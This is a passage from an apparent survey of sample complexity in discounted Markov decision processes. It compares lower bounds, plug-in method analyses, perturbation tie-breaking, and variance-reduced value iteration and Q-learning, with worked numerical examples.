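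The two problems differ only in rows j and k of the transition model. If the learner draws n_j and n_k samples from these pairs, the divergence between its data in the two problems is n_j kl(γ, γ+ε′) + n_k kl(γ+ε′, γ). Averaging over all choices of j and k turns this into a requirement on the average number of samples per pair. In Zurek and Chen's theorem, a learner who fixes its sample counts in advance and loses at most ε/27 with probability at least 1−δ needs a total of at least

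(SA/96) × log(SA/(8δ)) / ((1−γ)³ε²).

The theorem holds for γ of at least ½, δ up to ¼, at least two states and three actions, and ε up to H_γ/2. Since the learner's actual accuracy is ε/27, the bound covers accuracies up to H_γ/54. It cannot extend to H_γ, because that accuracy requires no samples.

With a million states, ten actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, there are about nine million problems. The required divergence is 20.4, and one sample from each of the two pairs contributes 0.00116 of that, so the learner needs about 17,500 samples per pair on average. The formula in the theorem gives only about 190, because Zurek and Chen rounded loosely at several steps.

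Their upper bound for the plug-in method has the same form, but at this accuracy of 1/27 it requires about 23 billion samples per pair. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ by a factor of more than a million here, even though the method is "optimal up to constant factors". A normal approximation suggests that the plug-in method would need about 250,000 samples per pair on these problems, so most of the gap probably comes from the constants in the upper bound.

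### What each lower bound covers

Zurek and Chen's argument depends on oblivious sampling, which makes n_j and n_k the same in every problem. An adaptive learner can draw many samples from pair k when its early results look promising and few otherwise. It can then reach a divergence of log(m/δ) by taking extra samples from the planted pair alone, which adds almost nothing to the total.

A lower bound for adaptive learners must therefore count samples differently. Feng, Yin and Yang (2019), in *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?*, asked how many samples a learner saves if it has a rough model of the environment. If, under that model, all actions in each state are equally good, the learner saves at most a constant factor, and their lower bound then applies to learning from scratch.

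The proof starts from a reference problem in which the first action is best in every state where the learner has a choice. It then alters the problem by raising the value of one other action in one state until that action beats the first. If the learner samples this action fewer than about H_γ³ log(1/δ)/ε² times on average in the reference problem, then with probability at least ¼ it sees data that lead it to choose the first action and that are at least 4δ times as likely in the altered problem as in the reference problem. In the altered problem it therefore still chooses the first action with probability above δ, which is more than the allowed failure probability. The same argument applies to every other action whose value could have been raised, so the learner must sample each of them that often in the reference problem. Because the argument uses average sample counts within a single problem,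 it allows the learner to choose its queries adaptively.

This argument compares only two problems at a time, so it gives log(1/δ) instead of log(SA/δ). It also applies only to learners that return one action per state, with δ below 1/40 and ε at most about H_γ/43. Zurek and Chen's theorem also covers policies that choose actions at random, which is why their proof needs the threshold of 2/3.

Chen and colleagues prove another lower bound, with a factor of log(SA). They compare all the altered problems with one reference problem and apply Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably anyone can identify one of many hypotheses when the average divergence is small compared with the logarithm of their number. If the learner draws fewer than a small constant times H_γ³ log(SA)/ε² samples from each state-action pair, it fails with probability at least ¼ on some problem. The theorem fixes the allowed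 failure probability δ, so it does not show how the required number of samples grows as δ shrinks.

Chen and colleagues prove the same bound for estimating Q⋆. In their problems the best action is better than the others by more than 2ε, so an estimate of Q⋆ within ε is enough to identify the best action. The reverse is less clear, because a learner might find a good policy without estimating Q⋆ for every pair. Sidford and co-authors argued in 2018 that a learner could obtain Q⋆ by evaluating its policy afterwards, so a lower bound for Q⋆ would apply to policies too. Zurek and Chen point out that this extra step needs adaptive queries and may take about as many samples as the bound. The argument therefore works only for some numbers of actions and does not give the exact logarithm.

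| Lower bound | Task | Sampling | Logarithm multiplying SA H_γ³/ε² | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues, 2013 | Estimate Q⋆ | Adaptive | log(SA/δ) | Gaps in the proof |
| Feng and colleagues, 2019 | Find a deterministic policy | Adaptive | log(1/δ) | ε up to about H_γ/43 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Find a deterministic policy or estimate Q⋆ | Same n for every pair | log(SA) | Failure probability fixed at ¼ |
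| Zurek and Chen, 2026 | Find any stationary policy | Oblivious | log(SA/δ) | Accuracy up to H_γ/54 |

### Gaps in the 2013 proof

The 2013 theorem of Azar and colleagues is the only one in the table that combines adaptive sampling with the full log(SA/δ). Zurek and Chen report that its proof is incomplete.

Azar and colleagues first consider a single state-action pair. If the learner samples this pair too rarely, its estimate of Q⋆ there is off by more than ε with probability above some δ₀, in at least one of two problems that differ slightly in the probability of staying in the same state. Across all pairs, a learner with too small a budget must sample at least a sixth too rarely. If the errors at these pairs are independent, the chance that none occurs is at most (1−δ₀) raised to the power SA/6. The overall failure probability is then at least about SA δ₀/12, and keeping it below δ requires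 δ₀ to be at most about 12δ/(SA), which is how SA enters the logarithm in the lower bound.

The first gap is that Azar and colleagues consider only estimators that use a pair's own samples, on the grounds that samples from different pairs are independent. In the problems they define, however, the same unknown probability governs every pair, so a sample from one pair gives information about all the others. A learner who knew this could pool its samples to estimate that probability, and the total number it needed would not grow with SA.

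The second gap would remain even if each pair had its own probability. The proof treats the errors at different pairs as independent given the number of samples from each. That is true of oblivious sampling, but an adaptive learner uses earlier results to decide how many samples to draw. For example, it could sample two pairs in turn until both have stayed equally often. The two estimates are then equal, so if the true probabilities are also equal, either both estimates are wrong or neither is.

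The powers of S, A, H_γ and ε still hold despite these gaps, since Feng and colleagues obtained the same powers under adaptive sampling without either step. Chen and colleagues still credit the 2013 paper with the first tight lower bound, though they prove their own version differently. However, the factor log(SA/δ) now lacks a complete proof for adaptive learners. It may well be correct for estimating Q⋆, because the learner has to get all SA values right, but there is more reason to doubt it for finding a policy.

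### What adaptive queries might save

The doubt comes from best-arm identification, the task of finding a nearly best action in a bandit. A learner that samples all A actions equally often needs on the order of A log(A/δ)/ε² samples in the worst case, because it must keep every inferior action from looking best by luck. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour removed the log A with an adaptive method called median elimination, which samples every remaining action equally often, discards the half with the lower averages, and repeats. A round discards a good action only if its own average is too low or many inferior actions look too good at the same time, and the chance of this does not grow with the number of actions. Later rounds use more samples per action, but the number of actions falls faster, so the total stays of order A log(1/δ)/ε². Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved a matching lower bound in 2004,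 and Feng and colleagues built their proof on it.

The same method would work on Zurek and Chen's problems. A learner who knows that exactly one pair is planted could treat all m candidates as actions of one large bandit and find the planted pair with about m H_γ³ log(1/δ)/ε² samples. So this set of problems cannot be used to prove a lower bound with a log(SA/δ) factor for adaptive learners.

In a general MDP, the learner has to choose well in every state. If each state were a separate bandit, the learner could run median elimination in each one with a failure probability of δ/S, and log(S/δ) would replace log(SA/δ). With a million states, ten actions and δ = 0.01, as in the earlier example, this would lower the logarithm by about 11%, from 20.7 to 18.4. The bound of Feng and colleagues would allow it to fall to 4.6. In most MDPs, however, the value of an action also depends on what the learner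 does in other states, so the learner cannot compare the actions in each state separately. Whether adaptive queries can reduce the logarithm is still an open question.

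## Why the policy can be judged on the samples that produced it

The plug-in method matches the lower bounds only if the true value of the learned policy π̂ is not much lower than its estimated value. By the second version of the simulation identity, the error in the estimated value comes from one-step errors on π̂'s estimated values. If the planner is exact, these values are V̂⋆, the optimal values in the empirical MDP. Bernstein's inequality would bound the one-step errors directly if V̂⋆ were fixed before sampling, but the learner computes both V̂⋆ and P̂ from the same samples.

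In principle, this dependence could ruin the estimate. Suppose an action leads to each of a million states with equal probability, and the learner draws 1,000 next states. If the states' values lie between 0 and 10 and are fixed before the draw, the standard error of the estimated average is at most 0.16. But if the values are chosen after the draw, with 10 for every state that came up and 0 for the rest, the estimated average is 10 while the true average is at most 0.01.

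One way to rule this out is to prove a bound for every policy the planner might return. There are A^S deterministic policies, so each can have a failure probability of only δ/A^S, and the logarithm in the bound grows to at least S log A. With a million states and ten actions, this is 2.3 million, compared with 21 for log(SA/δ) at δ = 0.01. The number of samples grows in proportion to the logarithm, so covering all policies at once multiplies the number of samples by about S. In 2013, Azar and colleagues avoided this factor only for very small ε. Variance-reduced algorithms break the dependence by drawing fresh samples at each stage of planning, but the plug-in method uses one set throughout.

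### Freezing one state

The samples from a state s affect the values of other states only through trajectories that pass through s, and only through a single number, V̂⋆(s). In the machine example, the broken state is worth 0.9 times as much as the working state, so an operator who knew V̂⋆ for the working state could compute it for the broken state without using the breakdown data.

Agarwal and colleagues base their 2020 proof on this fact. For a state s and a number u, they define an absorbing MDP, a copy of the empirical MDP in which every action in s keeps the learner in s and earns (1−γ)u at each step. The total discounted reward from s is then u. All other states keep their rewards and estimated transitions. The argument has five steps.

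1. The absorbing MDP does not use the samples from s. For a fixed u, its optimal values are therefore independent of those samples, and Bernstein's inequality applies to their average under each estimated row of s.
2. If u equals V̂⋆(s), the absorbing MDP has the same optimal values as the empirical MDP. The Bellman equation is unchanged at every other state, and at s it holds by construction.
3. The number V̂⋆(s) itself depends on the samples from s, so the proof cannot simply fix u at this value. But changing u to u′ changes every optimal value by at most |u − u′|, because the reward in s changes by (1−γ)|u − u′| and a trajectory collects it for at most H_γ discounted steps.
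4. It is therefore enough to consider a finite grid of values for u. Hoeffding's inequality shows that V̂⋆(s) is very likely to lie within a distance of order H_γ²√(log(SA/δ)/n) of the true value V⋆(s). With H_γ² evenly spaced points in this interval, some point is within about √(log(SA/δ)/n) of V̂⋆(s).
5. A union bound makes Bernstein's inequality hold for all state-action pairs and all grid points at once. The bound for the nearest grid point then carries over to V̂⋆, with a small correction for the distance between them.

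With a million states, ten actions and γ = 0.9, the union bound covers ten million state-action pairs with 100 grid points each. At δ = 0.01, the grid raises the logarithm from 21 to 25, whereas a union bound over all deterministic policies would raise it to 2.3 million. The learner never constructs the absorbing MDPs, which are used only in the proof. Statisticians call this a "leave-one-out" argument, and Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, credit Agarwal and colleagues with bringing it to MDPs. Later work extended it to games, and Zurek and Chen's 2026 analysis does not use the grid.

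### From one-step errors to a good policy

Let E be the largest error in the estimated action-values of π̂, and let L = log(8SA H_γ/δ). The freezing argument bounds each one-step error by √(8L/n) times the standard deviation of V̂⋆ at the next state, plus smaller terms. But the total-variance bound applies to V^π̂, the true values of the learned policy. If the planner is exact, V̂⋆ and V^π̂ differ by at most E in every state, so their standard deviations differ by at most E too.

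Along a trajectory, the standard deviations of V^π̂ accumulate to at most √(2H_γ³). This holds for every policy in the true MDP, so it does not matter that π̂ depends on the samples. The differences of up to E accumulate to at most H_γE. Hence

E ≤ γ√(8L/n) × (√(2H_γ³) + H_γE) + smaller terms.

E appears on both sides, and its coefficient on the right is α = γH_γ√(8L/n). When α is at most ½, moving this term to the left at most doubles the remaining terms, so E is of order √(H_γ³L/n). A similar argument bounds the error for the optimal policy π⋆.

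The resulting theorem holds for γ of at least ½ and ε up to √H_γ. With probability at least 1−δ, if n is at least a constant times H_γ³ log(SA H_γ/δ)/ε², then

V^π̂ ≥ V⋆ − ε − 9H_γ ε_opt in every state.

Here ε_opt is the planner's tolerance, the most by which the action-values of π̂ may fall below the optimal ones in the empirical MDP. The factor H_γ appears because the proof allows the planning error to add a one-step error at every step of the trajectory. When γ = 0.9, keeping the last term below 0.1 requires a tolerance of about 0.001.

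Any planner can be used, and reaching such a tolerance takes little computation. Value iteration needs about H_γ log(1/ε_opt) rounds, and since P̂ has at most SAn nonzero entries, each round takes time proportional to the number of samples. Its total running time is about SA H_γ⁴/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Policy iteration solves a system of S linear equations in each round. For ε up to 1, a randomised planner by Sidford and co-authors reduces the running time to nearly the number of samples.

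### Too few samples for the proof

For α to be at most ½, n must be at least 32γ²H_γ²L. In the example with a million states and γ = 0.9, this is about 65,000 samples per pair. Apart from constants and logarithms, the minimum sample size is H_γ² per pair, or SA H_γ² in total. At that size the error bound is about √H_γ, which is why the theorem covers ε only up to √H_γ. For γ = 0.9, √H_γ is 32% of the range of possible values, and for γ = 0.99 it is 10%.

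Known lower bounds ruled out useful learning only below about H_γ samples per pair. For γ = 0.99, this left a gap between 100 and 10,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 1,000 samples, the minimax rate corresponds to an error of about 32 on a scale from 0 to 100, but nobody knew whether the plug-in method, or any other, could achieve this. Chen and colleagues write that until fairly recently, much of reinforcement learning theory gave sharp guarantees only above some very large sample size, so researchers understood little about learning from scarce data.

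Li and colleagues traced the threshold to the factor α. Their repeated expansion of the error for a fixed policy avoids α and needs only n well above H_γ. The expansion applies Bernstein's inequality to several lists of numbers, such as the policy's true values and the accumulated standard deviations of those values, which depend only on the true MDP and the policy. It would therefore also work for π̂ if, for each state-action pair, π̂ belonged to a small set of policies that does not depend on that pair's samples.

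To obtain such a list, Li and colleagues froze a single state-action pair instead of a whole state. In their absorbing MDP, taking action a in state s earns u and keeps the learner in s, while the other actions in s work as before. With the right u, the optimal values are again those of the empirical MDP, and a nearby grid point gives nearly the same values. The optimal policy can still differ, though. If 5 breakdowns in 18 draws make hard and gentle running look equally good, even a tiny change in u can change which one the planner returns.

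### Breaking ties with a little randomness

The first remedy of Li and colleagues is to add a small random number to each reward before planning. The numbers are independent and uniform between 0 and ξ, and the learner needs no new samples. A near-tie between two actions can survive only if the random numbers happen to fall in a very narrow window. With probability at least 1−δ, the perturbed empirical MDP therefore has a unique optimal policy, whose action in each state beats every other action by more than

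ω = ξδ(1−γ)/(3SA²).

If the grid is fine enough that moving to the nearest grid point changes the action-values by at most ω/4, the optimal policy stays the same. The grid needs at most 8H_γ²/ω points per pair, and the sample size depends on this number only through its logarithm, so ω can be very small.

In their main theorem, Li and colleagues set ξ to a constant times (1−γ)ε/(S⁵A⁵). For a million states, ten actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, their proof uses a perturbation of about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ and a grid of about 7 × 10⁵⁰ points per pair, but the logarithm rises only to about 140. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding this perturbation to a reward of 1 would leave the reward unchanged. They chose the fifth power only to show how little perturbation is enough. Dividing by SA instead also works and gives a perturbation of about 3 × 10⁻⁹.

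The perturbation changes the value of any policy by at most ξH_γ, which is negligible. The optimal policy of the perturbed MDP is ε-optimal in the true MDP with probability at least 1−δ if n is at least a constant times H_γ³ log(SA H_γ/(εδ))/ε². This holds for every ε up to H_γ, so the minimum sample size falls to about SA H_γ in total. Ignoring logarithmic factors, no method can guarantee a policy better than a random guess with fewer samples than that. The gap between the best action and the rest also lets value iteration or policy iteration find the optimal policy of the perturbed MDP exactly, in about H_γ log(SA H_γ/(εδ)) rounds.

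The second remedy keeps the rewards unchanged but changes how the learner chooses actions. The learner numbers the actions, computes Q̂⋆ and draws one random threshold between 0 and ξ. In each state, it takes the lowest-numbered action whose estimated value is within the threshold of the best. Exact ties no longer matter because the numbering settles them. A small change in Q̂⋆ can alter the choice only if the threshold is extremely close to one of the SA gaps between an action's value and the best value in its state. This is unlikely for a random threshold, so the policy is stable even without a unique optimum. The policy from this conservative planner is at most ξH_γ worse than optimal in the empirical MDP, and it has the same guarantee as the policy from the perturbed planner.

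### The full range without perturbation

Both remedies change the plug-in method slightly, so it remained unclear whether the original method also worked with few samples. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, proved that it does. If the planner returns a policy within 1/n of optimal in the empirical MDP, then with probability at least 1−δ its loss in the true MDP is at most

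H_γ √( C log³(SA n H_γ/δ) × (span of V⋆ + span of V̂^π̂ + 1) / n ),

where C is a constant. Each span is at most H_γ, so the loss is of order H_γ^1.5/√n up to logarithms, for every n. The range of ε therefore extends to H_γ without any perturbation.

A near-tie can change the policy completely while hardly changing the values. The expansion of Li and colleagues uses lists that depend on the policy, so they had to keep the policy stable. Zurek and Chen also apply the simulation identity repeatedly, but to powers of the value function. Bernstein's inequality turns the error on V into a sum of variances. They rewrite these variances using the Bellman equation, and most of the terms cancel, leaving a one-step error on V². Repeating the argument leaves an error on V⁴, then on V⁸, and so on, with a smaller contribution each time. The number of rounds grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm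 of the size of the values. For the learned policy, the lists are simple functions of its values in the empirical MDP, so freezing states as Agarwal and colleagues did is enough to handle the dependence.

The spans also make the bound sharper for easy problems. In the machine example, the broken state is always worth γ times the working state in both the true and the empirical MDP, so both spans are at most 1. With γ = 0.99, the bracket is then at most 3, rather than the worst case of 201, and the bound guarantees a given accuracy with about 67 times fewer samples.

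The bound cannot in general omit the span of V̂^π̂, even when the span of V⋆ is small. For each n, Zurek and Chen construct a problem with two states, two actions and an effective horizon of n², in which the span of V⋆ is at most 2. With probability at least 1/25, the samples make the span of the estimated values far larger, and the plug-in policy loses at least a fifth of H_γ.

The cubed logarithm greatly increases the number of samples required. For a million states, ten actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, leaving out constants, the 2020 theorem of Agarwal and colleagues requires about 23,000 samples per pair and the 2024 theorem about 69 million. The minimum sample size at which the theorem applies also rises, from 2,300 per pair to about 470,000, because the logarithms outweigh the reduction from H_γ² to H_γ. The 2024 theorem has the smaller minimum only when the effective horizon is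 several thousand steps. It mattered mainly because it showed that the plug-in method needs no modification. In November 2026, Zurek and Chen replaced the cubed logarithm with log(SA/δ).

The table leaves out constants throughout, and logarithms in the column for the smallest n.

| Result | Method | Largest ε | Smallest n | Logarithm multiplying H_γ³/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues, 2013 | Plug-in | √(H_γ/S) | S H_γ² | log(SA/δ) |
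| Agarwal and colleagues, 2020 | Plug-in | √H_γ | H_γ² | log(SA H_γ/δ) |
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | Perturbed or conservative plug-in | H_γ | H_γ | log(SA H_γ/(εδ)) |
| Zurek and Chen, 2024 | Plug-in | H_γ | H_γ | log³(SA n H_γ/δ) |
| Zurek and Chen, 2026 | Plug-in | H_γ | H_γ | log(SA/δ) |

### A proof without variances

Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025), in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*, analyse the plug-in method without freezing states or adding up variances. They start with problems that last a fixed number of steps H and whose transition probabilities may change from step to step. The learner draws n next states for each combination of state, action and step. Picking one of the n samples for every combination gives a deterministic model, which they call a world. Each policy has a fixed total reward in a world, and the expected value of that reward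 over the random samples is the policy's true value.

There are n^(SAH) worlds, and a policy's average reward over all of them equals its value in the empirical MDP. This average can be rearranged as an average over batches, each containing n worlds that share no samples and are therefore independent. Hoeffding showed in 1963 that his inequality still holds for an average of such batches, even though the batches depend on one another. By Hoeffding's bound, the estimated value of a fixed policy is thus at least as reliable as the mean of n independent total rewards. This is close to the trajectory-tree method of Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999), in which a learner grows independent random trees of possible futures and uses the same trees to evaluate every policy.

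The learned policy still depends on the samples, and Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues deal with this by covering all A^(SH) policies at once. Their total for the plug-in method is of order

(SA H³/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + SH log A).

Li and colleagues have a bound of order SA H⁴ log(SAH/δ)/ε² for the same setting. The new bound has one fewer factor of H in front of log(1/δ), but it also has the term SH log A, which comes from counting policies. Ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller only when δ is below roughly A^(−S), which is 10^(−1,000,000) for a million states and ten actions.

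Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues also prove that, for H above 200 and ε below 1, any method needs on the order of SA H³ log(1/δ)/ε² samples on some problem to estimate the optimal action-values at the first step. They note that the same bound holds, up to a constant, for finding an ε-optimal policy. For problems with a fixed number of steps, the plug-in method is therefore optimal up to a constant factor as δ tends to zero with everything else fixed. Their upper bounds assume only that the total reward lies in a known range, so individual rewards may be large or negative.

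In discounted problems the transition probabilities stay the same at every step, so the plug-in method pools its samples across steps. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues truncate the horizon to H̄ steps, where H̄ is about H_γ log(4H_γ/ε). This changes any value by at most ε/4. Each world then uses up to H̄ samples from each pair, so n samples provide about n/H̄ independent total rewards, each between 0 and H_γ. Their mean has an error of order H_γ/√(n/H̄), or about H_γ^1.5/√n. This gives the usual third power of the horizon in the sample complexity without the total-variance bound, because Hoeffding's inequality is applied to whole trajectories instead of single steps.

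Some worlds use the same sample at two different steps, however, and their rewards may then be biased. The share of such worlds is at most SA H̄²/n, so the proof needs n to be large compared with SA. The theorem covers every ε below H_γ and every δ, with a total of order

(SA H_γ³/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S log A + SAε),

up to logarithms of H_γ and 1/ε. The summary formula in the paper omits S log A, but the theorem itself includes it. The bound matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors as δ tends to zero. With a million states, ten actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, it requires about a trillion samples per pair, far more than the million entries in each row of the model. Even for the two-state machine, with ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.04, it requires about five million samples per pair, while the direct calculation for that machine showed that a hundred are enough.

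## Variance-reduced value iteration and Q-learning

The plug-in method collects all its samples before planning. A learner can instead run value iteration directly on the simulator, drawing new next states each time the Bellman equation requires an average. The new samples are independent of the values being averaged, so Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities apply without absorbing MDPs. The learner can also discard each sample after using it. In 2018 this approach produced the first algorithm that finds ε-optimal policies with about H_γ³/ε² samples per pair for every ε up to 1. The 2013 guarantee for the plug-in method had the same rate but covered only very small ε.

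### Sampling afresh in every iteration

Let (Pv)(s, a) be the average of v(s′) over the states s′ that can follow action a in state s. Each round of value iteration sets v(s) to the maximum of r(s, a) + γ(Pv)(s, a) over actions a. If the learner estimates these averages from samples, the errors from successive rounds accumulate over the effective horizon. To keep the final error near ε, each average must be accurate to about (1−γ)ε.

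The values can be as large as H_γ, so by Hoeffding's inequality an accuracy of (1−γ)ε takes about (H_γ/((1−γ)ε))² = H_γ⁴/ε² samples per pair. Value iteration needs about H_γ iterations, up to a logarithm, so the total is about H_γ⁵/ε² samples per pair. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, that is 10,000 samples per pair in each of about ten iterations, or 100,000 in all, compared with 1,000 at the minimax rate.

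Even this many samples guarantee only accurate values. The greedy policy can lose H_γ times the error in the values, so a learner who wants an ε-optimal policy would have to estimate the values to within ε/H_γ, which raises the power of the horizon in the sample bound to seven. The bound for phased Q-learning, which also runs value iteration on fresh samples, has the same power.

### Estimating only the change

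The values change little from one iteration to the next, yet this learner estimates every average from scratch. Variance reduction, which had already sped up stochastic gradient methods in optimisation, avoids the repetition. Suppose the learner has a list of values v₀ that is within u of the optimal values V⋆. Every later average splits into two parts:

Pv = Pv₀ + P(v − v₀).

The term Pv₀ is the same in every iteration, so the learner estimates it once, from a large batch of samples. The term P(v − v₀) changes, but it is an average of numbers no larger than about u in magnitude. Estimating it to within about (1−γ)u takes (u/((1−γ)u))² = H_γ² samples per pair, whatever the value of u. Over H_γ iterations, these batches total about H_γ³ samples per pair.

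By then the error has fallen from u to u/2. The learner sets v₀ to the new values and starts another round with new samples. The first round starts from v₀ = 0, whose error is at most H_γ, so about log₂(H_γ/ε) rounds are enough.

The size of the large batch remains to be chosen. In a first paper in 2018, Sidford, Wang, Wu and Ye chose it using Hoeffding's inequality, which gives H_γ⁴/u² samples per pair. Their algorithm therefore needed about H_γ⁴/ε² + H_γ³ samples per pair, still one factor of the horizon above the lower bound.

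Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2018) removed that power with the total-variance bound in *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process*. By Bernstein's inequality, a large batch of m samples estimates (Pv₀)(s, a) with an error of about 1/√m times the standard deviation of v₀ at the next state. Since v₀ is within u of V⋆, this standard deviation exceeds that of V⋆ by at most u. The learner reuses the estimate in every iteration of the round, so its errors add up along a trajectory, but the standard deviations of V⋆ add up to only about H_γ^1.5 under the optimal policy. A batch of H_γ³/u² samples is therefore enough. The learner fixes v₀ before drawing the large batch and uses the batch only to average v₀, so the proof needs no further argument about dependence.

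For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, seven rounds reduce the error from 10 to 0.08. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the large batches contain 10, 40, 160, 640, 2,560, 10,240 and 40,960 samples per pair. The total is about 55,000, and the last batch is three quarters of that. Each small batch contains 1,000 samples per pair, or 7,000 for the seven rounds.

For ε = 1, four rounds are enough, and the small batches use most of the samples, 4,000 per pair compared with 850 for the large batches. Allowing a larger error shrinks the large batches but leaves the small ones at H_γ³ per round. Sidford and colleagues therefore prove their guarantee only for ε below 1, and note that the algorithm may not be optimal outside that range.

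### Keeping the values too low on purpose

Accurate values would still not guarantee a good policy if the learner simply acted greedily at the end. Sidford and colleagues instead keep a policy π alongside the values v and make sure that, in every state,

v(s) ≤ r(s, π(s)) + γ(Pv)(s, π(s)).

Applying the same inequality to the values on the right replaces them with another step of π, and repeating this gives v ≤ V^π in the limit. No policy's value exceeds V⋆, so V^π lies between v and V⋆. If v is within ε of V⋆, then V^π is too, so π is ε-optimal with no extra factor of H_γ.

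To maintain the inequality, the learner subtracts a safety margin from every estimated average, so that with high probability the estimate is below the true average. For the large batch, the margin comes from Bernstein's inequality and the sample variance. For the small batches, it is a fixed (1−γ)u/8. The learner then changes a state's value and action only if the new value is higher. These margins are of the same order as the sampling errors, so they increase the number of samples by only a constant factor.

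In the machine example, the inequality rules out the greedy learner's mistake of running the machine gently forever. If π runs the working machine gently, the inequality becomes v ≤ 0.8 + 0.9v, so v is at most 8. The optimal value is 8.47, so a learner whose value is within 0.4 of the optimum must have chosen to run the machine hard.

The resulting theorem holds for ε and δ between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1−δ, the algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy with a total of order

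(SA H_γ³/ε²) × log(SA H_γ/(δε)) × log(H_γ/ε)

samples. Its running time is of the same order if each call to the simulator takes constant time, and it stores only a few numbers per state-action pair. Although the learner draws samples while planning, it can fix the number for each pair in advance, so the sampling is still oblivious.

The constants are large here too. With the values that Sidford and colleagues suggest for them, a problem with a million states, ten actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01 needs about 120 million samples per state-action pair in the last large batch alone. Zurek and Chen's guarantee for the plug-in method requires 32 million per pair in total.

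### Why ordinary Q-learning is slower

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the most widely used model-free methods, meaning methods that learn values or policies without estimating the transition probabilities. With a simulator, it draws one next state s′ for every pair in each iteration and moves its estimate a little towards what that sample suggests:

Q(s, a) ← (1−η) Q(s, a) + η (r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)),

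where the maximum runs over all actions a′ and the step size η lies between 0 and 1. The choice of step size matters a great deal. With η = 1/t in iteration t, the number of iterations can grow exponentially with the effective horizon. With η = 1/(1 + (1−γ)t), it grows only polynomially.

For the second choice, Wainwright (2019) proved in *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* that about σ²H_γ³/ε² iterations are enough for small ε, where σ is the largest standard deviation of the optimal value at the next state. Since σ can be of order H_γ, the worst-case bound is H_γ⁵/ε². To test whether Q-learning is really this slow, Wainwright simulated it on a five-state version of Azar and colleagues' chains, where σ² is only of order H_γ and the bound grows with the fourth power of the horizon. Wainwright concluded from the simulations that the number of iterations ordinary Q-learning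 needs grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the horizon in the worst case.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, proved that Q-learning's sample complexity scales as the fourth power of H_γ, up to logarithms. For ε up to 1, Q-learning estimates Q⋆ to within ε using about H_γ⁴/ε² samples per pair, with either a suitable constant step size or one that decreases like 1/(1 + (1−γ)t). They also constructed a problem with four states and two actions in which, after T iterations, the mean squared error in some state is at least a constant times H_γ⁴/(T log² T). This lower bound holds for γ of at least ¾ when Q-learning starts from zero and uses either kind of step size. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, H_γ⁴/ε² is 100 million samples per pair, compared with one million for the minimax rate.

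In the proof, the extra factor comes from the maximum in the update. Suppose two actions in a state are both worth 5, and the estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two averages 5.56. Q-learning uses the larger estimate to update the states that lead to this one, so the overestimate spreads and can accumulate over the horizon. In Wainwright's five-state problem, the two actions are equally good in every state, so estimation error alone determines which one the maximum picks.

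A very small step size would average out the noise, but the initial error would shrink too slowly. In the worst case, each iteration multiplies the initial error by 1 − (1−γ)η, so η must be at least about H_γ/T for T iterations to remove it. With only one action, there is no maximum to take, and Q-learning becomes temporal-difference learning, a standard way to evaluate a fixed policy. Li and colleagues proved that temporal-difference learning achieves the minimax rate of H_γ³/ε² samples per state, up to logarithms, without variance reduction.

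### Variance-reduced Q-learning

In a second paper of 2019, Wainwright's *Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal*, a small change to the update brings Q-learning down to the third power as well. Write T̂(Q) for the target r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) computed from a single sample. The learner keeps a reference estimate Q̄ and computes its average target T̃(Q̄) from a large batch. It then updates

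Q ← (1−η) Q + η (T̂(Q) − T̂(Q̄) + T̃(Q̄)).

Both single-sample targets use the same next state s′, so most of their noise cancels when Q is close to Q̄. If the reference were Q⋆ and its average target were known exactly, the noise would vanish at Q⋆, and the error would shrink geometrically even with a constant step size. In practice, the learner improves the reference in stages called epochs. Each epoch has about H_γ³ single-sample iterations and halves the error. Epoch m also uses a batch of about 4ᵐH_γ² samples per pair.

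The large batch in epoch m has 4ᵐH_γ² samples per pair, so the size of the last one depends on the learner's initial error. Reducing the error from H_γ to ε requires 4ᵐ to reach (H_γ/ε)², which makes the last batch H_γ⁴/ε². Wainwright therefore splits the run in two. The first part reduces the error from H_γ to √H_γ, which takes about H_γ⁴/H_γ = H_γ³ samples per pair. The second part restarts the count of epochs from there, so 4ᵐ only has to reach H_γ/ε² and the last batch is H_γ³/ε². These smaller batches are enough because, by the total-variance bound, the batch in epoch m causes an accumulated error of about √H_γ/2ᵐ, which halves each epoch.

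For rewards between 0 and 1, the total number of samples is of order SA H_γ³ log(SA H_γ/δ) log(H_γ/ε)/ε², which is the minimax rate up to logarithms for ε up to 1. This guarantee is for estimating Q⋆. Unlike the algorithm of Sidford and colleagues, variance-reduced Q-learning does not keep its value estimates below the values of a policy, so acting greedily on its output can still lose a factor of H_γ in accuracy.

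Wainwright also compared the two versions of Q-learning in simulations, plotting the error against the number of samples. At γ = 0.50, where the effective horizon is 2, they converged at very similar rates. At γ = 0.85, where it is 6.7, variance-reduced Q-learning had a clear advantage. Its error fell in steps, one per epoch. The algorithm behaved much the same when the batches grew by a factor other than four. The comparison illustrates the direction of the effect, but two short horizons are too few to estimate a power of H_γ.

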